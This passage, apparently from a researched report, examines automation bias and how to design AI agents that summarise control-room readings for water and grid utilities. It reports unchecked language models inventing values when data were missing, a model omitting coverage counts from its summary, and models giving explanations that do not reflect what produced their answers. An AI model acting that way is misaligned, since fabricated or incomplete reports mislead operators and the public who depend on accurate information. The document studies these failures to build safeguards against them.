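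Those percentages are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that 8.3% of cadets' answers and 18.2% of the public's followed it. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because it counts everyone who kept their first answer when the AI was right, apparently including people who had agreed with the AI from the start. Each cadet had five easy trials, about 44% of them with AI advice, which makes about 519 trials with advice across all cadets. The analysis covers 516, so it can't have left out many in which the cadet and the AI agreed.

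Cadets also receive training in AI and in making decisions under pressure, which the researchers suggest explains their better results. But the cadets were already better at the task before receiving any advice, scoring 77% in practice rounds against 52% for the public, which is barely above chance. The public also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they couldn't separate the effect of training from the effect of West Point's admissions process.

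A smaller study tested people whose job is closer to reading an instrument. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone accepted the AI's wrong figure. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11%.

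Wrong advice can also do damage without fully replacing someone's judgement. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice, which is

w = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If an operator would have estimated storage at 65% but settles on 72.5% after reading 80% in a report, they have given the report a weight of 0.5. Earlier research had found an average weight of about 0.3 across many kinds of advice, and 0.54 for family doctors using AI to assess cancer risk. With a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's figure influenced the pathologists' final answers nearly as much as their own first estimates did. Time pressure increased the AI's influence. Time pressure didn't make the pathologists accept wrong advice more often, but when they did accept it, their answers were further from the truth.

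### Whether experts do better at their own jobs

Online workers paid by the task have little reason to check carefully, and their mistakes don't disrupt a town's water supply. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, suspected that this explains much of the disagreement among studies of automation bias. Of the studies they reviewed, nine had found the bias and four had not. All four that had not found it tested experts on tasks from their own work. When studies of such experts did find bias, the evidence was much weaker. Most of the stronger results came from crowd workers on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, or from experts on tasks unlike their jobs.

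This is the best reason to think control-room operators would do better than the experiments suggest, but it rests on comparing a few studies that also differed in other ways. Many of the studies that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than checking a fact and makes people rely on the AI more. Ziadeh and Knoche also note that people rely on AI more when there are more variables to consider, and a grid control room has thousands.

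Airline pilots are a useful test because they are highly trained and used to automation. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots had to choose where to divert a flight, with or without AI support. In one scenario, the AI recommended Hanover, which the airline also preferred, but the airport was running out of capacity for more aircraft. One of the eight pilots without AI chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with six, four and three out of eight with AI, depending on the system's design.

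The groups are so small that, if AI made no difference, a gap as large as one against six would still appear by chance about 2% of the time, and gaps as large as the other two about 14% and 28% of the time. Still, the result is a serious objection to the idea that expertise alone is enough. The pilots were experts doing a realistic version of their own job, and in at least one design most of them followed a recommendation that asking air traffic control would have shown to be wrong.

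Simulated control rooms are closer to the setting of an aggregating agent, although the participants are often students. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used a simulated formaldehyde plant with 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, whose average age was 25. They were split into four groups of 23 with different levels of support, the most advanced of which included an AI. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) used a similar simulator, in which a suggestion box showed some participants the likely cause of a coming failure before the alarm sounded. Both studies were designed to measure how much AI support helps. Testing whether people notice when the AI is wrong would require showing them incorrect suggestions.

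A simulator session lasts hours, whereas a control-room operator may read an agent's reports every night for years. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, surveyed research on AI agents that help run computer networks and cloud services, with a search that ran to the end of August 2026. They judged the evidence comparatively strong for agents that only read and diagnose, and much less complete for agents that change settings or act on their own. An agent that aggregates readings belongs to the first group, but evidence that it can diagnose faults doesn't show that staff will notice when a diagnosis is wrong.

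### Why missing readings are harder to notice

Nearly all of these experiments tested commission errors by showing participants a wrong figure or recommendation that they could reject. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design couldn't test omissions, because participants had no chance to change their answer in trials without advice. The 7% in the pathology study likewise counts only cases in which someone accepted wrong advice.

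When a reservoir is missing, the operator has no figure to doubt and must go through the whole list to find the omission. A 1999 experiment by the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick suggests how easily people miss such omissions. Students monitored gauges in a simplified flight simulator, some with an automated aid that announced most events. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had never had an aid, even though both groups had the same working gauges. Ziadeh and Knoche describe a similar effect in tasks such as searching images, where tired people look only at what the AI has highlighted.

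Silence also means different things on different nights. If *p* is the chance of serious trouble on a given night, and *m* is the chance that the agent fails to mention it, then after a report with no warning the chance of trouble is

P(trouble | no warning) = pm / (pm + 1 − p),

assuming that the agent raises no false alarms. On an ordinary night, with *p* at 1% and *m* at 5%, this comes to about one in 2,000. In a storm that cuts radio links, *p* might be 30% and *m* 25%, and the chance of trouble behind a quiet report is then about one in ten. An operator who has learned from hundreds of ordinary nights that a quiet report can be trusted has learned something true that stops being true when it matters most.

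For the same reason, a better agent may be harder to supervise. A review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A supplier who halves the agent's error rate therefore can't assume that half as many errors will reach the public. The less accurate aid still isn't preferable, since it is wrong more often.

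### Too many alarms and too little practice

The usual argument for an aggregating agent is that operators already miss things without one, and the accident reports support this. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, MISO's system registered breakers opening on FirstEnergy's lines, but its operators missed the alarms, partly because they had to look up which line each breaker belonged to. At about 15:00, another MISO tool listed several hundred possible violations of grid limits. An agent that reduced this information to "the Harding-Chamberlin line is out of service" would have been very useful.

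Operators at Texas City had grown used to the tower's high-level alarm. In the 19 most recent startups, the tower had exceeded the alarm level 65 times and spent more than 50 hours above it. Operators filled the tower high on purpose because they feared that a low level would damage the furnace. On the day of the explosion, the alarm stayed active from 3:09 a.m. but gave them no new information. If an agent puts "three reservoirs not reporting" in every report because three old radios fail every night, staff will probably get used to that line too.

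An agent that reduces operators' workload can also gradually weaken their ability to recognize unusual readings. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes over routine work and leaves people the rare, difficult cases, which the routine work used to prepare them for. An operator who once scanned twelve levels every hour knew that reservoir 4 always drops at breakfast time and reservoir 9 never does. After two years of reading summaries instead, the same operator may not find it strange when reservoir 9 drops.

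Studies of pilots and doctors give this some support. In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation turned off. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying, including recognising failed instruments. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported that after Polish clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. The doctors were not randomly assigned, so the drop might have had other causes, such as a change in patients or workload.

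A utility could measure how an AI affects its own staff with a design like that of *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024), which divided 78 professional data annotators into three equal groups. Two groups worked with different versions of an AI while the third worked by hand, and then all three worked by hand. Because nobody had the AI's help in the second part, any difference between the groups there comes from the AI's effect on their habits.

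### Training, forced checks and raw data

Letting operators experience the agent's failures before they depend on it is the remedy with the most relevant evidence. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The half who had met wrong diagnoses during training later checked significantly more of the underlying data before accepting a diagnosis, although they still didn't check everything they should have. By contrast, Beck and colleagues found no benefit from three wrong suggestions at the start of the task. A likely reason is that people learn nothing from errors they don't recognise, so a trainer who deliberately leaves a reservoir out of a practice report should tell the operator afterwards.

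Utilities could also keep planting faults after training, because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures of luggage missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Suppose an agent sends one report an hour and hides a gap in 2% of them. An operator working twelve-hour shifts would see a faulty report about once every four shifts. Adding one planted fault per shift would raise the share of faulty reports to nearly 10% and let the utility track how many planted faults its staff catch.

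Airports already test whether screeners notice weapons by inserting images of fictional ones into the X-ray display and telling the screener straight afterwards. Testing control-room operators this way would need more care, because an operator might send a crew to a reservoir in response to a planted reading, or dismiss a real emergency as another test. It would be safer to plant wrong or missing readings in copies of old reports that staff review at quiet times, although staff who know it is an exercise will be more alert than usual.

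Forced checks have weaker support. Many companies would start by making the operator tick a box to confirm each report. Ticking a box takes no more thought than ignoring the report, and the company can later use the record against the operator. The experiment with greenhouse gas figures points to a less obvious mistake, which is making a report harder to reject than to accept. If rejecting it means filling in a form and accepting it takes one click, staff will reject fewer reports. A fairer rule would require the same effort either way. For example, the operator would have to enter the number of reservoirs with current readings before accepting or rejecting the average. In principle, the operator would then notice the three missing readings, but this needs a trial in a real control room.

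Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that the most effective designs push people to verify the output independently. It also found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An agent that confidently explains how it calculated 80% might therefore make operators less likely to question the figure.

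Better evidence supports showing people the raw data before the AI's answer. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation first, and make more accurate decisions when they form their own view before consulting it. At the water company, the screen could show the twelve levels, three of them blank, and add the agent's summary only after the operator had looked at them. The operator would then already know about the blanks when reading "average storage is 80%".

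Looking at the data first does not catch every error. The workers who checked greenhouse gas figures had the original table on the same screen and still missed about a quarter of the figures that came from the wrong place. At Texas City, the raw data itself was wrong. Checking the data also takes time, and an operator as short of time as the one at Texas City will skip it. A better display would not have made up for the lack of a second control-room operator there. BP's own reviews had called for one during startups, first in 1999 and again in 2001, but managers never applied this to restarting the tower.

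Where there is too much raw data to show, operators can still catch some errors by reviewing a sample. CAISO's analysts could review 25 of the 500 nightly outage requests before seeing Genie's output. At about three and a half minutes each, this would take an hour and a half, compared with nearly 30 hours for all 500. If Genie misses a problem in 2% of requests, the analysts would find about 15 misses a month, provided they didn't miss the same problems themselves. The reviews would also keep them in practice for nights when Genie fails and they may have to do the job themselves.

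## Whether a reporting system can be built to show its own faults

Reviewing a sample of requests by hand would catch some of an agent's errors, but reports that showed their own gaps would be better. Engineers disagree about whether a system that contains a language model can do this reliably. Some would keep language models out of the path between the sensor and the control room, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Others would let a model choose what to look up and how to word the report, as long as ordinary software with fixed rules supplies the numbers and checks the result.

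### The case for keeping language models out

Knuckey argues in an opinion column, *AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid* (2026), that variable output is unacceptable in a control room. In Knuckey's view, the same question under the same conditions should get the same answer every time, and the system should be able to answer "I don't know." According to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), language models don't naturally give the same answer every time, because engineers usually build in some randomness.

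Restricting a model to a utility's own documents doesn't solve the problem. Yuriy Yuzifovich, a technology chief at the software company GlobalLogic, told Knuckey that such a system usually gets the answer right, but "when it doesn't, you don't know when", so staff would have to verify every answer.

GlobalLogic sells an alternative, so its executives have a commercial interest in this argument. They propose using language models in advance to turn manuals and procedures into explicit rules, which experts check before anyone relies on them. The models' output can still vary, but only at a stage when people have time to correct it.

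The argument is strong for questions that a utility asks every night, such as how much water is stored on average, because a conventional program can answer them the same way each time. It is weaker for questions nobody anticipated, such as which of tomorrow's repairs could affect a reservoir that is already low. No program exists for that question, so without an agent an employee would have to search several databases, and may also miss something.

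A repeatable answer can also be wrong. A conventional program that skips stations that send no data will report 80% every time three reservoirs drain and their radios fail, although such a consistent fault is easier to find in testing.

### Numbers that the model never writes

Research prototypes for the power grid mostly take the second approach. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes Argonne's assistant, in which the language model interprets a question and chooses a calculation, conventional engineering software performs it, and the results go into labelled fields. Every number in the reply is supposed to match one of those fields. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes a different assistant, for assessing new grid connections, that also checks the numbers after the model has written its answer.

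A stricter design never lets the model write a number. Ordinary software would calculate the reservoirs' average storage and save it as F1, with the number of current readings as F2 and the number expected as F3. The model would write "Average storage is F1, from F2 of F3 reservoirs", and the software would replace the labels with the values. The software would reject any sentence where the model had typed a figure itself, so the model could no longer invent a level of 78% for reservoir 11.

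But the agent could still request the wrong calculation. Jin and colleagues had six models identify the five most critical lines in a standard test network. Five of the models gave the same list and put the worst overload at 137%. GPT-5 Mini gave a slightly different list and put it at 165%. The researchers had no reference answer for this task and suggest that GPT-5 Mini may have found stress that the others missed. A control-room operator who received only one of these answers could not tell from it that another model would have given a different one.

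Instructions to the model are a weaker safeguard than software that rejects bad output. GridMind's instructions include a rule never to fabricate results, but a model can fail to follow it. Meng and colleagues similarly write that physical requirements in a prompt can't replace numerical checks.

### Keeping coverage and quality flags attached

Software needs a list of expected readings to detect missing ones. The water company's list would contain the twelve reservoirs, the unit each one reports in and the maximum acceptable age of a reading. The table shows how fixed rules might treat five readings if that maximum is 15 minutes.

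| Reservoir | Value received | Age | Quality flag | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2 minutes | Good | Include |
| 4 | 4.0 metres | 3 minutes | Good | Convert to 80%, then include |
| 6 | 79% | 1 minute | Doubtful | Include, and name the reservoir in the report |
| 9 | 80% | 6 hours | Good | Count as missing |
| 11 | None | None | None | Count as missing |

The software that calculates the average would also count how many reservoirs it covers and attach that count to the result. A second agent would then receive "80%, from nine of twelve reservoirs" as a single item, and couldn't pass on the 80% alone. The software should print the coverage itself, because a model that only chooses which labeled figures to include could use the 80% and leave out the nine and the twelve.

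Counting also catches faults in the calculation. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that applies fixed rules after each step of an AI agent's work, without using a language model. For example, an agent combining two tables may incorrectly pair every row of one with every row of the other. A model reviewing its own work wouldn't flag the result because it looks like a normal table, but the monitor can detect that it has far too many rows.

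If a water company's agent made this mistake when combining twelve reservoir levels with twelve capacities, the table would have 144 rows instead of 12. In the earlier example, where the three drained reservoirs were twice as large as the others, the reservoirs were 56% full overall. The faulty table would give 65%, because pairing every level with every capacity cancels out the differences in size. That figure wouldn't look suspicious, but a rule requiring twelve rows would stop the report.

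These rules can't detect that a reservoir is missing from the list, or that a sensor is drifting if its readings arrive on time and are flagged as good.

### A separate path for critical alarms

A report can have full coverage and still leave out something urgent, such as a low-chlorine alarm. A second model can catch some omissions, as Shin found, but it also raises false alerts. For the most dangerous conditions, a utility can send alarms straight from SCADA to the operator's screen, so that they don't depend on any model. The agent could explain an alarm but could not delay, reword or cancel it.

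CISA gives a reason for this arrangement, warning that people who rely too heavily on AI can miss critical safety information if the AI misses it. Also, an alarm path that doesn't include the agent keeps working when the agent fails.

The list of alarms on this path has to be short, or it would recreate the flood of alarms the agent is there to reduce. A utility might include only alarms that require action within minutes. But someone has to choose them in advance, so the list won't cover a dangerous combination of readings that nobody foresaw, like the pressure and temperature at Three Mile Island.

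The direct path can also fail silently, as FirstEnergy's alarm program did in 2003, so it needs a monitor like the one NERC requires grid companies to have. For example, the alarm program could send a test signal every minute to a separate timer that sounds its own alarm if the signal stops.

### Checking readings against physics

Software can also compare flows in and out, which would have exposed the false level at Texas City. Suppose meters show 100 litres a second entering a district and 55 and 30 leaving through two mains, while the amount in storage grows by 5 litres a second. The unexplained flow is

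100 − 55 − 30 − 5 = 10 litres a second.

Before reacting, the company has to allow for ordinary measurement error. If the typical error is 2 litres a second for the inflow and 1 for each of the other three measurements, the typical error in the balance is √(2² + 1² + 1² + 1²), or about 2.6. The gap of 10 is nearly four times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The cause could be a leak, unmetered water use or a faulty instrument, but the calculation can't show which.

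Software can run the same test on an AI agent's report and, if the figures disagree, withhold the report or show the discrepancy beside it. The meter readings and the agent's storage figure must cover the same period, or a normal change in flow could look like a fault.

A sample report in GridMind shows why it matters what the software does after such a check. The report gives electricity demand on the test network as 4,242.0 megawatts and generation as 3,868.4. Generation should slightly exceed demand, because lines lose some power, but it falls short by 373.6 megawatts, or nearly 9% of demand. The software calculated this gap, and the agent mentioned it in its notes with some possible explanations. But the report also described the solution as good and listed no voltage or line violations, so a hurried reader could take the result as sound.

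Jin and colleagues describe a check that should trigger another attempt, or a question to the user, when power doesn't balance to within a tiny tolerance. In their example, the report appeared despite an imbalance. A control room would need a rule that holds back the whole result until someone resolves the imbalance.

In *eGridGPT*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) propose using a simulated copy of the grid to check an AI model's suggestions. The model suggests actions, the simulation tests how each would affect power flows, and the operator sees only those that appear safe. A person makes the final decision because eGridGPT "is not legally accountable". This design is better suited to checking advice, such as switching a line off, than statements about current conditions, because a simulation that starts from a wrong reading will accurately calculate the consequences of the wrong situation.

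The published test of eGridGPT doesn't show how well this filter works. In that test, Choi and colleagues had a model match equipment names between two descriptions of a grid, which took minutes instead of weeks. In December 2025, NLR still presented it as an open question whether a chatbot could be trustworthy enough to help control-room operators.

### How grid software finds a bad reading

Grid control centres have long used a more powerful version of the balance check. Their software combines many overlapping measurements into one estimate of the voltages and flows across the network, a process that engineers call state estimation. The estimate is the one that best fits all the measurements together, giving more weight to accurate instruments. In mathematical terms, the software chooses the state *x* that minimises

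J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ².

Here zᵢ is a measurement, hᵢ(x) is the value it should have if the network is in state *x*, and σᵢ is the instrument's typical error. The measurement's residual is zᵢ − hᵢ(x) at the best-fitting state.

The test for bad readings has two parts. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) explains the first, in which the software compares J with a threshold from the chi-square distribution. If J is above the threshold, the measurements disagree by more than ordinary error would explain, and at least one is probably bad. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) describes the second, which looks for the bad measurement. The software divides each residual by its expected spread. If the largest result exceeds a set limit, often 3, the software removes that measurement, recalculates the estimate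 and repeats the test until no result exceeds the limit.

In the water district, the four original measurements alone would all have scaled residuals of 3.8, so the test couldn't identify the bad one. Suppose the company installs a second inflow meter, which shows 90 litres a second. The company then has three estimates of the inflow: 100 from the old meter, 90 from the new one, and 90 from adding the outflows to the storage gain. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each has a typical error of 2.

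The best fit is the average, 93.3. J is 16.7, well above the usual threshold of 6.0 for this case. The scaled residual is 4.1 for the old meter and 2.0 for each of the other two estimates, so the software removes the old meter's reading. The other two estimates are both 90, so the missing 10 litres a second were probably a meter fault, not a leak.

The test can fail when errors agree. If a technician had miscalibrated both meters in the same way, both would show 100, and the software would throw out the correct figure of 90. *SOCP Convex Relaxation-Based Simultaneous State Estimation and Bad Data Identification* (2018) demonstrates this on a three-bus electrical network. The standard test found the bad measurements when their errors conflicted but found none when the errors agreed. The paper's proposed method found them in both cases, though results from such a small network are weak evidence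 of how it would perform on a real grid.

The residual test also can't check a reading that no other measurement overlaps with, such as one from a lone chlorine sensor at a remote reservoir, because the best fit will match that reading exactly, whatever its value. The test assumes that the software has the right map of the network, which MISO's model lacked on the afternoon of the 2003 blackout. And because the test is applied to readings as they arrive, before any agent uses them, it can't detect when an agent averages nine sound readings and presents the result as the average of twelve.

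### A test on the Greek grid

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) reports the most detailed test of a language model behind fixed checks. The test used an assistant for control-room staff, built around a computer model of the Greek transmission grid with historical measurements from European and Greek grid databases.

When someone asks for yesterday's highest demand, the language model chooses one of nine permitted tools and fills in the dates. The checking layer, which is ordinary software, rejects a request for an unknown tool or an impossible date. Otherwise, it runs the tool and gives the model a short summary in which each result has a label, a unit, a time and a source. The model writes its answer with labels in place of the values, and the layer inserts the values. If the model types a number, the layer withholds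 the answer and sends a standard version of the results instead. Each answer ends with a list of the values it used and their sources.

The layer also has rules for incomplete data. It never turns a missing measurement into zero. It reports a failed simulation as unavailable, so a reader can't mistake it for a simulation that found no problems. If fewer than half the expected samples in a time series are present, the layer replaces the answer with a message about the missing data.

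Mylonas and colleagues tested the assistant on 118 tasks. Of these, 62 were ordinary questions about measurements, notifications, the network or simulated power flows. The others covered malformed requests, missing data, failed services, actions that needed approval and attempts to manipulate the system. They ran every task five times with Mistral-Nemo, a model with 12 billion parameters, for 590 runs in all. They then ran every task three times with each of four models, including Mistral-Nemo, for another 1,416 runs.

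The assistant succeeded in 93.7% of the 590 runs. In all 590 runs and all 1,416 runs, the layer enforced its four rules: the assistant used only permitted tools, stayed within its step limit, took no action with outside effects without the operator's approval, and copied every number from recorded results or the checked request. The rules also held against the attempts to manipulate the system.

The layer inserts the numbers itself, so its perfect record on them mainly shows that the code did what its designers intended. The 1,416 runs also repeat the same 118 tasks, which use only 87 different wordings, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests would be.

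The comparison with other versions of the assistant is more informative. In one, the researchers removed the checking layer and let the same model write its own answers from the raw results. In another, they kept the layer but replaced the language model with a program that chose a tool by matching words in the question. Each version ran every task three times.

| | Model with checks | Model without checks | Word-matching program with checks |
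|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in which all numbers had support | 100% (199 of 199) | 39.2% (107 of 273) | 100% (199 of 199) |
| Ordinary questions with the right tool and request | 96.8% | 95.2% | 77.4% |
| Ordinary questions completed successfully | 92.5% | 47.3% | 77.4% |

Without the checks, the model still chose the right tool almost as often, but it frequently gave figures that the results didn't support. In all 30 runs where the data was missing, the model invented values. A control-room operator would have received a number each time, with no sign that the database didn't contain the data.

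The 39.2% figure overstates what the number checks achieve alone, because the researchers removed several protections at once and also changed the model's instructions. In a separate test on 44 numerical tasks, they turned off only the summaries and the check on the finished answer. Every number still had support in 93.2% of answers, a smaller drop than when they made all the changes together.

The word-matching program failed all twelve tasks that needed more than one step, because it could take only one. On the other 50 ordinary questions it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 94% for the language model on the same questions in the main test. These results give some support to people who would leave language models out, since the language model added nothing measurable on simple, predictable requests. But the questions were generated from templates, and a program with a fixed vocabulary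 would probably do worse with the way tired staff phrase things. Even on the templated questions, it answered two about wind power with figures for solar.

Randomness mattered, though less than Knuckey's argument might suggest. The main test used a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible. At 0.7, the model chose the right tool and request for 91.9% of ordinary questions, down from 96.8%. The checking layer's rules held at both settings, so the added randomness made the assistant less useful but didn't let invented numbers through.

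The checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, while a typical answer took about two seconds. That weakens any claim by a supplier that such checks would slow its product too much. The main burden is writing the rules for each utility's data and keeping them current.

### Traceable numbers that answer the wrong question

Mylonas and colleagues could automatically check 315 answers against required facts, and 94.3% were correct. All 18 wrong answers contained numbers from real results. In eleven cases, the model had queried the wrong data. For example, it retrieved a forecast of generation instead of demand, or gave the figures for a neighbouring hour. The other seven answers listed the tables the model had searched instead of the ones it had found.

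The layer can guarantee where a number came from, but not that it answers the question. At the water company, an agent could retrieve reservoir 7's level setpoint instead of its actual level, and the layer would insert 80% with the correct unit and time. The source line would show the tag RES07_LEVEL_SP, so an operator who knew the tags could spot the mistake. That operator would also have less excuse for missing it than one who had received only the agent's sentence, without the source line.

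Nobody yet knows how often staff would read that line. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people corrected about 77% of figures that came from the wrong year or category. The agent retrieved the wrong data in 3.5% of its answers to the Greek questions. If that rate held and control-room operators corrected errors as often as the people in the experiment, they would still miss the error in about 0.8% of all answers. Operators may do better because they know their network, or worse because they have less time.

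Mylonas and colleagues plan to have the layer ask a clarifying question when two sources are easy to confuse. That would help with mix-ups someone has already thought of. A water company could start by listing every level that has a setpoint with a similar name.

The model still writes the words around the numbers. An agent could correctly report storage of 80% but wrongly add that supply is secure for the weekend, and no number check would catch the mistake. The list at the end of each answer also includes only the results the model used, so a worrying result that it did not use might not appear. A utility could restrict the agent to fixed phrases for judgements such as "normal" and "secure", with a rule for when each applies, but the agent would lose some of the flexibility the utility bought it for.

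The models in the study were also small by current standards, at 12 to 35 billion parameters. A stronger model would probably choose the right source more often and might invent less without the checks, although Shi and colleagues found that much larger models still often failed to mention missing data. The study doesn't show how a stronger model would change the gap between the checked and unchecked versions.

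No control-room staff took part in the study either. A script stood in for the operator and approved the actions the assistant proposed. The researchers next plan a control-room simulation that will test, among other things, whether people notice answers from the wrong source. The study shows that software can put the evidence on the screen, but it did not test whether operators will use it.

### How much missing data is too much?

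The Greek system's 50% rule would not have stopped the reservoir report. The report had nine of twelve readings, or 75%, and the rule requires only six, so the average of 80% would have gone out, at best with a note that the data were incomplete.

Mylonas and colleagues wrote the rule for samples taken over time, not across different places. If a few hourly readings are missing from the middle of a day, an operator can usually estimate them well from the readings on either side. But the levels in nine full reservoirs are little help in estimating the levels in three others whose pumps may have lost power.

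The rule could also mislead if the company applied it to each reservoir's own readings. Suppose a radio link failed six hours ago and the agent looks at hourly levels for the past day. It has 18 of the 24 readings, or 75%, which satisfies the rule, but the six missing readings are the ones that would show the reservoir draining. The rule would not stop the answer until the link had been down for more than twelve hours. A limit on the age of the latest reading would catch the problem much sooner.

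For an average across reservoirs, the company could base its threshold on how precise the answer has to be. If a share *c* of the reservoirs report and their average level is *a*, the true average must lie between

ca and ca + (1 − c).

With nine of twelve reservoirs reporting an average of 80%, that gives the earlier range of 60% to 85%. The width of the range is always 1 − c, so a rule requiring 50% coverage allows a range up to 50 percentage points wide. A company that needs to know the average to within a 10-point range must require at least 90% coverage, which means eleven of the twelve reservoirs. For the total amount of water, it should measure coverage by capacity instead of by number of reservoirs. If the three that didn't report are each twice as large as each of the others, they hold 40% of the capacity, and the range is 40 points wide.

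A strict rule would often leave operators without an average. Suppose each of the twelve reservoirs has a 2% chance of failing to report on any night, independently of the others. A system that required readings from all twelve would withhold the average on about 22% of nights, and requiring only eleven would reduce that to about 2%. In practice, storms cut several links at once, so the system would withhold the average mostly on nights when operators most want it.

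That is a reason to withhold only what the data can't support. Meng and colleagues write that missing data calls for additional evidence, and a useful refusal would help staff find it. The software could replace the average with "Nine reservoirs are at 80%. Reservoirs 3, 9 and 11 have not reported since 21:10." A supervisor would then know which pumps to check and where to send a crew.

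## Whether a bad report can be traced to its cause afterwards

Suppose the water company had no such safeguard, and its 03:10 report read only "Average storage is 80%." By breakfast, part of the town has no water. The company blames the agent, the integrator blames the radios, and the operator remembers nothing unusual. Nobody can apply any of the four views about who should be accountable until somebody finds out how reservoirs 3, 9 and 11 were left out of the report.

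### What a record has to hold

An investigator has to trace the reported figure from the screen back to the sensors. The table lists the records needed to do this and who might avoid blame if one of them were missing.

| Record | What it holds for the 03:10 report | Who may escape without it |
|---|---|---|
| Readings, with times and quality flags | Nine current levels, and three last values from 21:10 | The company, because nobody can show that its radio links had failed |
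| Queries | A request for levels less than 15 minutes old, which returned nine | The integrator, which can claim that the database lost three |
| Calculation | 720 ÷ 9 = 80, with no check against the list of twelve | The integrator, which can claim that the model made up the figure |
| Versions of the model and its instructions | A new model since Tuesday, and an instruction to write one sentence | The integrator, which can demonstrate a later version that works |
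| Text on the screen | "Average storage is 80%." | The integrator, which can claim that the report gave the coverage |
| What the operator did | Closed the report after four seconds and called no crew until 06:40 | The operator, or the company if it gave one person too much work |

With all of these records, the investigator can reconstruct what happened that night. The company had let the batteries in three radios run down. The agent asked for recent levels, received nine and averaged them. The integrator's software never compared that count with the expected twelve. It passed the count to the language model, which left it out of the report. The previous model had usually mentioned the count, but the integrator had switched models on Tuesday without testing the new one on missing data. The operator closed the report quickly because a main had burst across town. The company is therefore accountable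 for the batteries, and the integrator for the missing check and the untested switch. The operator probably deserves little blame.

The record must include the text as the operator saw it, because the fault may be in the display. For example, the model may have written a second sentence about the three reservoirs that sent no readings, and a small screen may have cut it off.

Values that software has filled in also need to be labelled as such. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) describes a pilot in critical infrastructure in which generative AI would sort old equipment records and fill gaps in them, partly with synthetic data. An investigator who later finds a pump's capacity in such a database needs to know whether an engineer measured it or a model supplied it.

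Different companies usually hold these records, so each report needs a reference number that appears in all of them, and the clocks that timestamp the records have to match. Investigators of the 2003 blackout had trouble putting events in order because many recorders weren't synchronised. American grid companies must now keep the clocks on certain recorders within two milliseconds of standard time.

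Ordinary office software already logs who opened a document and when, so the operator's actions are often the easiest to record. A company that keeps only this log can prove that its operator closed the report after four seconds, but has no evidence of what the agent did. Partial logging can therefore shift blame onto the operator even if nobody intends it to.

### Why running the model again may not settle it

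If nobody saved the original text, the integrator may not be able to reproduce it by running the same question again. Dvorackova (2026) points out in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* that an AI system's behaviour depends on its data, configuration and policies, as well as on a model that can vary from run to run. Any of these may have changed by the time an investigator arrives. For example, the data historian may have filled the gap in the levels by interpolation, and the developer may have withdrawn the model.

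Even an unchanged model with its randomness setting at zero can give different answers to the same question. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes to 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes to 1. A server that handles several customers' requests together may add numbers in a different order when it is busy. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and every later word depends on that word.

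In 2025 researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt 1,000 times with the model's temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero, and got 80 different answers. When they made the server add numbers in a fixed order, all 1,000 answers matched, but the model ran more slowly. A utility could ask its supplier to do the same, but most suppliers run their models for speed.

Rerunning a report only once can also mislead. Suppose the new model leaves out the count in 30% of runs. If the integrator reruns the report once in front of a regulator, the count has a 70% chance of appearing, which would make the agent look sound. Even three reruns would all include the count about a third of the time.

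Repeating the run many times on the saved inputs is more useful. If the model omits the count in 60 of 200 runs, its true rate of omission is probably between about 24% and 36%. If the previous model omits it in only 2% of runs, Tuesday's switch is the likely cause. These tests can show that the fault was common enough for the integrator to have found it in testing, but they can't recover the sentence the operator read.

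The model's own account of why it left out the three reservoirs is also unreliable evidence of the cause. If asked, it will usually give a sensible answer, perhaps that it excluded old readings to avoid misleading staff. But it writes this explanation afterwards, and the explanation may not describe what produced the original sentence. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in their prompts so that the right answer was always option A. Models began to favour A even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

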